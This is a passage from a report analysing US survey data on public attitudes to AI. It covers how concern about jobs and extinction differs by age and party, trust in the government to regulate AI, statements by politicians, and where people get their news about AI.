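The 2021 group now spans two of Pew's age bands, where concern is at 55% and 51%. Concern within the group is therefore probably in the low 50s, about 20 points higher than five years earlier.

A period effect fits the data from 2021 to 2023 well, since concern rose by between 11 and 18 points in every age group. It doesn't fit the later data well, because after 2023 concern rose 13 points among under-30s but fell 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. Something must have happened after 2024 that mattered more to people in their twenties than to their parents' generation. It could be an event that affected them at a sensitive stage of life, such as when they were looking for a first job. The effect on people born around 2000 could also be lasting, but nobody will know until they are in their late thirties whether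 they still stand out.

### Teenagers and people in their twenties

Teenagers still at school do not seem to be the age group most wary of AI, which suggests that being born later does not make people warier.

The best data come from *The AI Paradox* (2026), a Gallup survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, conducted between 24 February and 4 March 2026 for the Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures. 42% said AI made them anxious, about the same as a year earlier. Anger rose nine points to 31%, while excitement fell 14 points to 22% and hope fell nine points to 18%. The most common feeling was curiosity, at 49%.

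Within this age range, the older members worry more. Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 83% of the adults in the sample thought AI tools designed to get tasks done faster would make learning harder in future, compared with 74% of school students. The Up and Up's *ai anxiety core* reports that people aged 14 to 21 used AI more regularly than those aged 22 and over and were less anxious about it. School students may also be getting used to AI under supervision. The share who said their school had rules on AI rose from 51% to 74% in a year, and 56% expected to leave school knowing how to use AI in daily life, up 12 points.

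This is weak evidence that stage of life matters more than year of birth. Students differ from working adults in many ways, and a single survey doesn't track the same people from school into work.

A poll for Research!America, which promotes medical research, suggests that wariness may fade again soon after people's early twenties. Respondents chose between saying that AI had tremendous potential to improve their lives and saying that it posed significant risks to their quality of life through lost jobs, lost privacy or abuse of data. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) reports that in January 2026, 60% of people aged 18 to 24 chose the risks. Among those aged 25 to 34, 37% chose the risks and 57% the benefits. Every other age group leaned towards the risks.

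The 25-to-34 result differs sharply from Pew's figures, in which majorities of both overlapping age groups were more concerned than excited. The question may explain part of the difference, because respondents who believed both statements had to pick one. Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey offers some evidence of an unusually keen group around this age. In that survey, 12% of millennials (born from 1981 to 1996) were very excited about AI, compared with 4% or 5% of every other generation. But 39% of millennials were also very concerned, as high a share as in any generation. People in their late twenties and thirties seem more likely to include a larger minority of enthusiasts than to be optimistic as a group.

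### Jobs

Young adults' expectations about jobs have worsened quickly. According to McClain and Park, the share of under-30s who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. The share rose by eight points among people aged 30 to 49, by three among those aged 50 to 64 and by five among those 65 and over. Gallup found a faster rise among under-30s, from 62% to 75% in a single year, while the share who expected more jobs fell from 14% to 5%.

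Most pollsters find that young people are now more pessimistic than older people, but CBS News (2026) found the reverse in a May survey of 2,064 adults.

| Survey, 2026 | Expected effect of AI | Under 30 | Older group | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Fewer job opportunities | 81% | 66% (baby boomers) | 70% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Negative effect on jobs over 10 years | 69% | 50% (65 and over) | 58% |
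| McClain and Park, June | Fewer jobs over 20 years | 73% | 63% (65 and over) | 71% |
| Gallup | Fewer jobs over 10 years | 75% | 84% (45–59) | 79% |
| CBS News, May | Fewer jobs | 57% | 66% (65 and over) | 65% |

CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) suggests that young people may be less worried about jobs because they are more familiar with AI. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, commented on the opposite result, that young people are more worried, and said that fluency with AI and optimism about work were moving in opposite directions. Familiarity with AI can't explain both findings.

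The way pollsters recruited people is a more likely explanation. YouGov conducted the CBS poll, and the young adults among its online volunteers seem unusually optimistic. In February and March 2026, Annenberg, which recruits at random, asked whether AI would be good or bad for the country, and 53% of under-30s and 32% of people over 65 expected it to be bad. A few weeks later, YouGov asked whether AI's effects on society would be positive or negative, and 44% of both groups chose negative. The age gap was 21 points in Annenberg's survey and zero in YouGov's, and the margin of error for comparing the two gaps is about 16 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The questions were worded slightly differently, but that should not affect one age group more than another.

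Careless answers could add to the problem. The CBS question had three options, so anyone clicking at random would choose "decrease" a third of the time. If one in five young respondents clicked at random, a true figure of 63% for "decrease" would appear as 57%.

The same caution applies to other signs of youthful optimism, most of which also come from YouGov. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 45% of under-30s thought AI was likely to bring economic gains for everyone, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) cites a February YouGov poll in which 22% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a positive effect on the economy, against 17% of all adults. In Annenberg's randomly recruited sample, young people were less optimistic than older people. Among under-30s, 16% expected a positive effect on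 the economy and 45% a negative one, compared with 21% and 29% of people over 65.

Recruitment methods don't fully explain why the surveys differ. Gallup's panel is also a random sample, and its under-30s were four points less pessimistic about jobs than adults as a whole. That difference may be noise, but the nine-point gap between them and people aged 45 to 59 is less likely to be. The safest reading is that young adults used to be less worried about jobs than middle-aged people and have roughly caught up, while people over 65 are the least worried in the surveys that recruit at random.

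People aged 30 to 49 are more worried about their own jobs than the young are. In Annenberg's survey of early 2026, 29% of under-30s were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 44% of people aged 30 to 49, 28% of those aged 50 to 64 and 8% of those 65 and over, most of whom were not working. Among people with jobs, about a third of under-30s and nearly half of those aged 30 to 49 were worried. People with mortgages and established careers may have more to lose. The question also doesn't cover the fear of never getting a job in the first place, which may be a 22-year-old's main worry.

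### Extinction

In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, the two groups were about equally concerned, at 43% and 44%. The figures were 43% for ages 30 to 44 and 48% for ages 45 to 64.

The youngest group had 283 people and the oldest had 209, so the margin of error on the gap between them is about 11 points after allowing for weighting. That rules out a gap of 30 points, but not a modest one in either direction. The warnings of September 2026 may since have affected one age group more than another.

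The national totals in the two polls were nearly identical, but concern fell by 17 points among the young and rose by 14 points among the old. The 2023 poll skipped the question for people who had already called extinction by AI impossible, but few of them would have said they were concerned, so this can't explain much of the change.

The 2023 gap also probably had little to do with AI in particular. Young adults were more concerned than older ones about extinction in general, by 62% to 29%, and 30% of them thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, compared with 13% of people over 65. The age gap for AI was about as large as those for climate change, asteroids and an alien invasion. Only nuclear weapons and world war worried all ages equally, perhaps because older people remember the Cold War.

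Careless answering would produce a similar pattern. Someone who ticks boxes at random on a four-point scale will appear concerned half the time, which raises the figure for aliens and barely changes the figure for nuclear war. But random ticking cannot push a result above 50%, so many of the 60% must have meant their answer.

One possible difference is that the young are less likely to rule the danger out. In 2026, 8% of under-30s said they were not at all concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 17% of people aged 65 and over, while 22% of under-30s and 15% of the older group were not sure. However, the gap between 8% and 17% only just exceeds the margin of error, and it is one of many possible comparisons.

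The generations differ widely in their worry about lethal uses of AI. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, Generation Z opposed the military using AI to select targets by 69% to 24%, while the Silent Generation, born from 1928 to 1945, supported it by 47% to 32%. This gap could reflect views of the military as much as views of AI, since young people were also the most opposed to the military using AI for surveillance.

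### Why young adults have soured on AI

Any explanation has to account for why most of the change came after 2024 and why it was largest among people in their twenties.

**Entry-level hiring** fits both. People starting out have to find an employer willing to train them, and AI does many of the tasks that firms used to give to beginners. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that unemployment among college graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% before the pandemic to 3.7% since 2022. The rise is small and began before young people's concern increased sharply. Axios adds that AI causes fewer job losses than people believe, and that remote work may have discouraged employers from training inexperienced staff.

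Young people's opinions depend on what they believe is happening, whether or not AI is really the cause. In a poll by Axios and the research firm Generation Lab, 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because of AI. In YouGov's spring poll, the figure for adults of all ages was about 13%, including cuts to hours and pay. Many people can know of a case even when few workers have lost their jobs. If each young adult knew 50 working people, and 0.6% of workers had lost their jobs to AI, about 26% of young adults would know someone who had.

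California Insider's *Gen Z Americans Grow More Skeptical and Angry About AI, Survey Finds* describes a second Gallup study, in which almost half of students on bachelor's degrees had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their major because of AI. Students in technology and vocational subjects were especially uneasy. A 55-year-old accountant does not face a similar decision about what to study. Among employed people aged 14 to 29, Gallup found that 48% thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed its benefits, up from 37% a year before.

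**Heavier use of AI** is a weaker explanation. YouGov (2026) found in February that younger adults are more likely to have tried AI, but in Annenberg's summer survey the heaviest users were people aged 30 to 49. In that group, 46% had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, compared with 37% of under-30s. People who use AI more also tend to feel more positive about it. In Gallup's survey of 14- to 29-year-olds, 18% of daily users said that AI made them angry, compared with 59% of people who never used it. Some of that difference must arise because people who are angry about AI avoid it.

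Attitudes worsened between 2025 and 2026 while use did not grow, with about half of Gallup's respondents using AI at least weekly in both years. Even among daily users, excitement fell by 18 points and hope by 11. If experience with the tools contributed to the decline, it was probably through disappointment, since the share who agreed that AI helps people work faster fell from 66% to 56%.

Young people worry about AI's effects on **school and creative work**. In the Gallup survey, 42% thought AI would hurt their ability to think carefully about information, and 38% their ability to come up with ideas. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in April that 58% of people aged 18 to 34 thought college students were more likely to use AI to avoid learning than to learn, compared with 47% of all adults. Annenberg found that 53% of under-30s expected AI to be bad for the creative arts, compared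 with 32% of people over 65. But Gallup's figure for careful thinking hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, so this worry may do more to explain young people's dislike of AI than the growth in that dislike.

The widest age gap in Annenberg's surveys was over the environment, which 67% of under-30s and 35% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to harm. Data centres use a great deal of electricity and water, and 70% of under-30s opposed new ones in their area. Research!America found that people aged 18 to 24 were more likely than others to name climate change as the country's most important health issue, and to say that a shortage of jobs would leave today's children worse off. When young adults tell Pew that they are more concerned than excited about AI, some may be thinking of its effects on the environment.

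Age groups get their news from different media, which could have spread any of these worries. They also hear different amounts about AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 34% of under-30s said they had heard a great deal about it, compared with 11% of people over 65. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, which asked voters to answer in their own words, found that younger voters worried most about the long-term economic effects, while older voters brought up misinformation more often. But when Annenberg asked about misinformation directly, 63% of under-30s expected AI to make online news and information less accurate, compared with 43% of people over 65. Older people may mention misinformation more often because they have fewer other complaints about AI.

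Concern may also spread through family conversation, in either direction between young and old. Gallup found that 59% of school students had talked to their parents about AI, and 83% of those had discussed how it might affect the world. But media or conversation could explain the change since 2024 only if young people's exposure had grown faster than everyone else's, and Annenberg's two surveys, four months apart, are too close together to test that.

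## How do left and right differ?

Since 2023, worry about AI has grown on the American left and held steady or fallen on the right. Republicans used to be more uneasy about AI in general than Democrats, but the two parties are now level. Liberals are now much more afraid than conservatives that AI will end humanity, though the two groups used to be about equally afraid of this.

### Level on one question, divided on another

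Anderson and Bishop give Pew's figures, by party, on whether AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The latest figures come from 5,023 adults surveyed in June 2025, and each party includes independents who lean towards it. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (September 2026) gives the figures on extinction, comparing self-described liberals (left-wing, in American usage) with self-described conservatives.

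| Question | Year | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 2023 | 46% of Democrats | 59% of Republicans | Right +13 |
| | 2025 | 51% of Democrats | 50% of Republicans | Left +1 |
| Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity (YouGov) | 2023 | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | Right +3 |
| | 2026 | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | Left +17 |

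Democrats' concern rose relative to Republicans' by 14 points in two years on Pew's question and by 20 points in about three years on YouGov's, a rate of six or seven points a year on both. The two findings look contradictory mainly because the gaps started in different places. Pew happened to ask just as Democrats were overtaking Republicans. If each party had kept moving at the same rate, about 54% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans would have been more concerned than excited by June 2026. McClain and Park put the national figure that month at 52%, which is consistent with such a gap but doesn't show that there was one.

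Republicans' unease about AI fell nine points in Pew's polling, while conservatives' fear of extinction hardly changed in YouGov's. Some conservatives may have become more hopeful about AI without thinking a catastrophe any less likely. That would change their answers to Pew's question, which asks people to weigh concern against excitement, but not to YouGov's.

The growing gap between the parties could also explain part of the age pattern in Pew's data. Adults under 30, who lean Democratic, have become more concerned since 2024, and people aged 50 to 64, who lean slightly Republican, have become less concerned. But people over 65 also lean Republican, and their concern has stayed the same.

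The 17-point gap on extinction is too large to be due to chance. In a poll like YouGov's spring 2026 survey, with 300 liberals and 300 conservatives, the margin of error on the gap would be about 10 points after weighting. It is harder to say when the gap opened. National concern fell after April 2023, to 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% in late 2024, so concern among liberals probably did not rise steadily from 42% to 61%.

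YouGov's spring 2026 poll used the same question but broke down the results by party instead of ideology. It found 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans concerned, a gap well inside the margin of error. This is compatible with the larger gap between liberals and conservatives, because many Democrats are not liberals. If half of Democrats were liberals, with 61% concerned, and the other half matched the national figure of 45%, the overall figure for Democrats would be 53%. But the poll would fit about as well if 55% of liberals had been concerned in spring and that share had risen over the summer.

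If liberals had already become more worried by spring, the change was probably among older liberals. Since 2023, fear of extinction had fallen among young adults and risen among people over 65, and liberals are younger than conservatives on average.

### Different reasons for the same unease

Democrats and Republicans can be equally uneasy about AI for quite different reasons, which a single question about concern does not separate. YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens in February and March 2026 about the effects of technology in general. Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to be concerned about the environment (75% to 39%) and economic inequality (70% to 44%), while Republicans were more likely to be concerned about moral values (75% to 63%).

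The Annenberg Public Policy Center, by contrast, asked about AI's effect on 13 areas over the next ten years. In each area, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect harm. The table shows results for some of these areas, along with the answers about AI's impact on the country as a whole.

| Expect a negative effect, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |
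| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| The economy | 45% | 30% | 15 |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 45% | 12 |
| Privacy | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| Mental health | 52% | 46% | 6 |
| The country as a whole | 41% | 36% | 5 |

The margin of error on each gap is about seven or eight points, so the parties may not differ at all on mental health or on the country as a whole. They differ most on the environment and the economy, which divided them long before AI. They are closer on privacy and children's safety, where they have no established disagreement. This suggests that people are fitting AI into political views they already hold, at least when the question names a familiar issue.

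Democrats and Republicans differ more in their concern about job loss when they think about their own work. In Annenberg's survey of early 2026, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Among those who were working, the figures were about 48% and 30%. Occupation may explain some of this gap, because Democrats are more likely to have degrees and office jobs, and AI is better at office work than at manual work such as plumbing.

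Unlike Annenberg, YouGov asked about extinction in its technology survey, though without mentioning AI. It found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A few weeks later, when the question named AI, the figures were six points higher among Democrats and 11 points higher among Republicans. The difference between those increases could be chance, but the results don't support the idea that Republicans are unusually relaxed about AI compared with other technologies.

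By September 2026, the parties had also diverged on how serious AI's risks are in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious. Counting only the strongest answer can exaggerate a gap, but it did not in the spring poll, where 21% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans were very concerned about extinction. Either the parties moved apart over the summer, or they disagree more about AI's risks in general than about extinction. In both cases, the agreement Pew found in 2025 seems to have been temporary.

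### Trust in the government

Democrats' and Republicans' opinions about who can control AI have shifted with the party holding the presidency. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares answers from 2024, when Joe Biden was president, with answers from February 2026, a year into Donald Trump's second term.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans |
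|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% |
| | 2026 | 74% | 61% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% |
| | 2026 | 65% | 53% |

The partisan gap in confidence in government swung by 29 points in two years, far more than any gap in worry about AI. Republicans became less distrustful, though 61% still had little or no confidence, while Democrats became much more distrustful. CBS News found the same pattern in May 2026, when Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI and Republicans were about evenly split.

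Democrats distrust the current American government to regulate AI, not regulators in general. When Pew asked 3,605 adults in March 2025 whether they trusted different authorities to regulate AI effectively, 36% of Democrats trusted the United States and 54% trusted the European Union. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and 33% trusted the European Union.

The parties' support for regulation seems less tied to who is president. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023, in which Republicans were less supportive of regulating AI than Democrats, even though a Democrat was president. Support rose in 2023, and by then most of the Republicans were in favour too. Annenberg surveyed the public in summer 2026 and found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too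 little to regulate AI. Some of that gap must reflect opinions of the Trump administration, because the question asked what the government had done so far.

If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, the gap in trust should therefore reverse again, with Republicans becoming more suspicious than Democrats. The gap in support for regulation should shrink but not reverse.

### Media, ideology and trust

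*In AI We Trust* (Yang, Krause and colleagues, 2024) used a nationally representative survey of American adults to examine how trust in the people and organisations that manage AI relates to opinions of the technology. In its model, trust raises support directly, because people are readier to back a technology when they trust whoever runs it, and indirectly, by making the benefits look larger or the risks smaller. The survey results fitted both effects.

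Yang and colleagues also found that liberals and conservatives differed significantly in how trust related to support for AI, and in how their media diets related to trust. Some of these links may have run in opposite directions. For example, a news habit could go with more trust among liberals and less among conservatives, and averaging the two groups could hide both links. The researchers concluded that Americans are beginning to interpret information about AI politically.

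The study appeared before Trump's return to office, so ideology was already shaping opinion before the parties' current positions on AI took hold. The study is weaker evidence about cause and effect. People choose news that suits their politics, and those who already like AI may trust AI companies for that reason. A survey taken at a single time can't separate these explanations from the one in the model.

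### What politicians have said

The elite-cue account predicts that a gap between the parties opens after their leaders take different positions. The leaders have done so, but Republicans in particular have heard contradictory messages from their own side.

The Trump administration has mostly treated AI as an opportunity that regulation could spoil. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* describes the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan as a move towards fewer regulations. An executive order in June 2026 modestly increased oversight of the most advanced models without abandoning that approach. A close ally on this has been Ted Cruz, the Texas senator who chairs the Senate committee responsible for technology. In 2025 Cruz backed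 a ten-year limit on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. He then proposed letting AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules.

Populist conservatives have been much more hostile to AI. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme before release. A month later Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public supported building it. Some religious conservatives share this view. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump in favour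 of AI as a tool, but against autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control.

On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has focused on workers. In October 2025, a report by his committee staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. That December, he called for a halt to new data centres. He has also warned that people could lose control of AI. Democrats who listen to him hear that large technology companies are to blame for both job loss and the risk of catastrophe.

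### Do voters follow?

The swing in trust is the best evidence that partisanship moves opinion on AI, but it does not necessarily mean that voters were following party leaders. A Democrat who trusted Biden's officials to regulate AI and does not trust Trump's may be judging two different governments. Opinions of companies are better evidence on this point, because the leading AI companies were much the same in 2024 and 2026. The Washington Times reports that 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. The companies had grown closer to the administration over that period, which gave Democrats a reason to dislike them even if no Democratic leader had criticized them.

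The timing doesn't suggest that voters simply followed their leaders. The share of Democrats with general unease about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, before Sanders's campaign and while their party was in power. Concern rose among Republicans in the same years, so ChatGPT and the news about it are likelier causes. Conservatives' fear of extinction was also about the same in 2026 as in 2023, even though a Republican administration had played down the danger. They may have ignored the administration, or Bannon and others on their side may have offset its message.

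Data centres are a clearer case of voters not following their party's leaders. The administration has promoted building AI infrastructure, yet Annenberg found that the share of Republicans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 39% in early 2026 to 54% that summer, well beyond the margin of error of about eight points. Opposition among Democrats rose by a similar amount, from 57% to 69%. A data centre can affect a household's electricity bill, water and view, so people may form opinions about it without guidance from politicians.

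Lay people can't observe AI catastrophe in that way, so leaders should have more influence over opinion about it. The 19-point rise among liberals is consistent with this, but it could also have occurred because liberals read more news about AI, or came to fear the technology because they disliked the people in charge of it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 81% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, a difference that may be too small to explain much. An experiment could help separate these explanations by telling some Republicans what Vance has said about AI, others what Bannon has said, and a control group nothing. If opinions barely moved, leaders' cues would probably matter less than the trends suggest.

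### Will AI go the way of climate change?

Climate change shows how quickly agreement between the parties can disappear. In the late 1990s, Gallup found Republicans and Democrats about equally likely to say that global warming had already begun. A decade later, Democrats were more likely to say so by more than 30 percentage points. Addressing climate change meant regulating industry, which the parties already disagreed about, and well-known Democrats became the most visible advocates for action.

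AI shares several of these features. Safety rules would restrict large companies, and Republicans have been less keen on such rules since at least 2022. The growth of data centres has tied AI to climate change, which may be why the environment produced the widest gap in Annenberg's table. Opponents of regulation can also argue that it would let other countries take the lead, which appeals especially to Republicans. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. Trump voters cared more about keeping the lead. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (Navigator Research, October 2026), from a Democratic-aligned polling group, found that Republicans had a more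 favourable view of AI than Americans overall.

But AI was still much less partisan than climate change in most of the research up to 2025. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used a probability panel from 2023 to 2025 to compare opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. People were most negative about AI scientists, largely because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences. Political ideology and media habits predicted opinions of AI scientists less well than opinions of the other two groups. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decisions, found in October 2025 that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. Its full model, which included several other personal traits, explained only 8% of the variation in concern.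 However, that study came soon after the lines crossed in Pew's data, when one would expect to find no difference.

Later polls still find a lot of agreement. More than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans don't trust AI to make ethical decisions, according to RealClearPolling. Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that worries about AI cross party lines. In the poll behind that story, eight in ten adults wanted the government to make it a priority to protect workers and keep AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). If Republicans and those who lean Republican are about 45% of adults, more than half of them must have agreed for the total to reach 80%, even if everyone else agreed. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) presents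 AI's environmental impact as common ground. That seems too strong given Annenberg's 21-point gap, although majorities of both parties oppose data centres near their homes.

Partisan division is not inevitable in Britain either, where NatCen, a social research institute, found that digital skills and income may influence attitudes to AI regulation more than political orientation does. American parties have had less time to settle their positions on AI than on climate change, and voters have not settled which party to trust on it. In September 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats the advantage.

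AI will probably become more partisan, but in a different way from climate change. Many Republicans came to doubt that climate change was a serious problem. With AI, 44% of conservatives still fear the end of humanity and 58% of Republicans want more regulation, so the parties will likely disagree more about whom to trust with control of AI and how much of the lead over China to risk. The outcome may depend most on the dispute within the right. If populists such as Hawley and Bannon lose it, ordinary Republicans will hear a single message from their own side for the first time, and their fear of catastrophe may start to fall, as their general unease already has.

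## What do people see and hear about AI, and where?

Most of what Americans see about AI in the news and in online video is about its current benefits and harms. Warnings of catastrophe make up a small part of both and are more familiar from films. What people see also varies with age, because young adults get much of their news from social media while people over 65 rely more on television.

### Where each age group gets its news

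Pew asked 5,166 American adults about their news habits in late August 2026. *News Platform Fact Sheet* (Atske, 2026) reports the share of each age group that got news from each source often or sometimes.

| Source | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 46% | 53% | 72% | 84% |
| Social media | 75% | 69% | 53% | 37% |
| News websites or apps | 59% | 69% | 73% | 61% |
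| Search engines | 72% | 72% | 73% | 61% |
| Podcasts | 37% | 37% | 30% | 22% |
| Printed newspapers or magazines | 14% | 19% | 20% | 35% |
| AI chatbots | 17% | 20% | 14% | 8% |

Older people are catching up with younger people in getting news from social media. According to *Young Adults and the Future of News* (Forman-Katz, Lipka and colleagues, 2025), 28% of people over 65 got news there at least sometimes in 2025, up nine points in a year, while the share among under-30s stayed level. But the generations use different sites. Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that 43% of under-30s regularly get news on Instagram and 39% on TikTok, compared with 8% and 4% of people over 65, who mostly use Facebook and YouTube.

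The age pattern is more certain than the exact levels. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) reports that 56% of under-30s in a June survey of 1,690 adults often got news from social media. People aged 65 and over were more likely than under-30s to use news websites and apps often (47% compared with 27%). Only 11% of all adults often got news from podcasts, which is close to Pew's 10%. But 41% often got news from social media, compared with 26% in Pew's survey, although the two pollsters asked almost the same question. Verasight recruits part of its panel by targeting people online, who may well spend more time on social media than other people.

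Young adults mostly don't seek out news. In 2025, 15% of under-30s followed it all or most of the time, compared with 62% of people aged 65 and over. Forman-Katz and colleagues also found that 70% of under-30s got political news mostly because they happened to come across it, compared with 38% of the oldest group. Under-30s were less likely than older people to get science and technology news often. Yet in Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, they were three times as likely as people over 65 to have heard a great deal about AI. They probably hear much of it at school, at work, from friends and in videos they would not call news.

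News influencers (creators with large followings who often post about current events) regularly reach 38% of under-30s and 21% of all adults. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 177* (2025) reports that 69% of people who get news this way mostly come across it by chance, and 52% believe most of the influencers they see have no connection to a news organisation.

Under-30s trust information from social media about as much as information from national news organisations. Half have at least some trust in social media and 51% in national news organisations, compared with 24% and 62% of people over 65. Shin (2026), in *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information*, used a stricter measure in an October 2025 survey of 2,954 adults, counting only people who trusted a source at least most of the time, and found a small gap even among under-30s. In that age group, 34% trusted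 social media for political information and roughly 40% trusted traditional media.

Atske notes that Democrats and Republicans use largely the same platforms, but they differ widely in their trust of traditional media. Shin found that more than half of Democrats and about a quarter of Republicans trusted traditional media, while about a fifth of each party trusted social media. Republicans are therefore much less likely than Democrats to trust a newspaper report about AI, while both parties are about equally unlikely to trust a TikTok video about it.

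### AI in the news

Journalists who write about the dangers of AI mostly cover harms that people can already observe. The most detailed evidence comes from Allaham and colleagues, who searched a database of online news for 40 AI-related terms. They downloaded 31,252 English-language articles published by outlets in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified 12,385 articles that reported harm from AI and sorted each harm into one of seven categories from an MIT catalogue of AI risks. On a test set of 300 harms the researchers had sorted by hand, GPT-4o scored 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy.

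The table gives the share of these articles that mentioned each of four categories. An article could mention several.

| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
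| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

The study has no separate category for catastrophe. "System safety, failures and limitations", which 20% of the American articles mentioned, would include both an AI escaping human control and an ordinary malfunction. Malicious use would include both a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus and online disinformation, which is a far more common subject. Catastrophe's share of coverage was therefore probably well below the total for either category. Job loss falls within the broad first category, so the study doesn't measure its exact share either.

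Extinction seems to have come up more in right-leaning American outlets than in left-leaning ones. Within the system safety category, right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that might kill everyone or escape control, while left-leaning outlets concentrated on shortcomings such as chatbots' weak safeguards. This impression comes from examples. Allaham and colleagues reported no count of articles about extinction, and only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from right-leaning outlets. If the difference was real, it did not leave conservatives more afraid, since fear of extinction has grown among liberals since 2023.

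Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets also meant different things by misuse. It appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets, which warned of officials using AI to suppress conservative views, and in 36.2% from left-leaning outlets, which worried about far-right propaganda. Centre-right outlets had the highest share of articles mentioning social, economic and environmental harm, at 40.2%, compared with 25.7% for right-leaning outlets, so coverage did not change steadily from left to right.

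Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles they found from suitable outlets, because the rest had disappeared or required a subscription or registration. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied three newspapers that charge readers: the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Three graduate students coded 208 articles about AI from July 2021 to June 2022, recording the benefits and costs each article mentioned, the people it quoted and any extravagant claims. Vicsek and colleagues count a period as hype only if such claims coincide with a rise in coverage. They found that the newspapers were mostly cautious and wrote more about everyday uses than about speculative futures. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI product were its developers or sellers.

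This evidence comes from just before ChatGPT's release, when AI coverage in the three papers had fallen from its 2019 peak. Coverage then surged in 2023. Earlier research tended to find more positive coverage. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found positive coverage that emphasised the economy.

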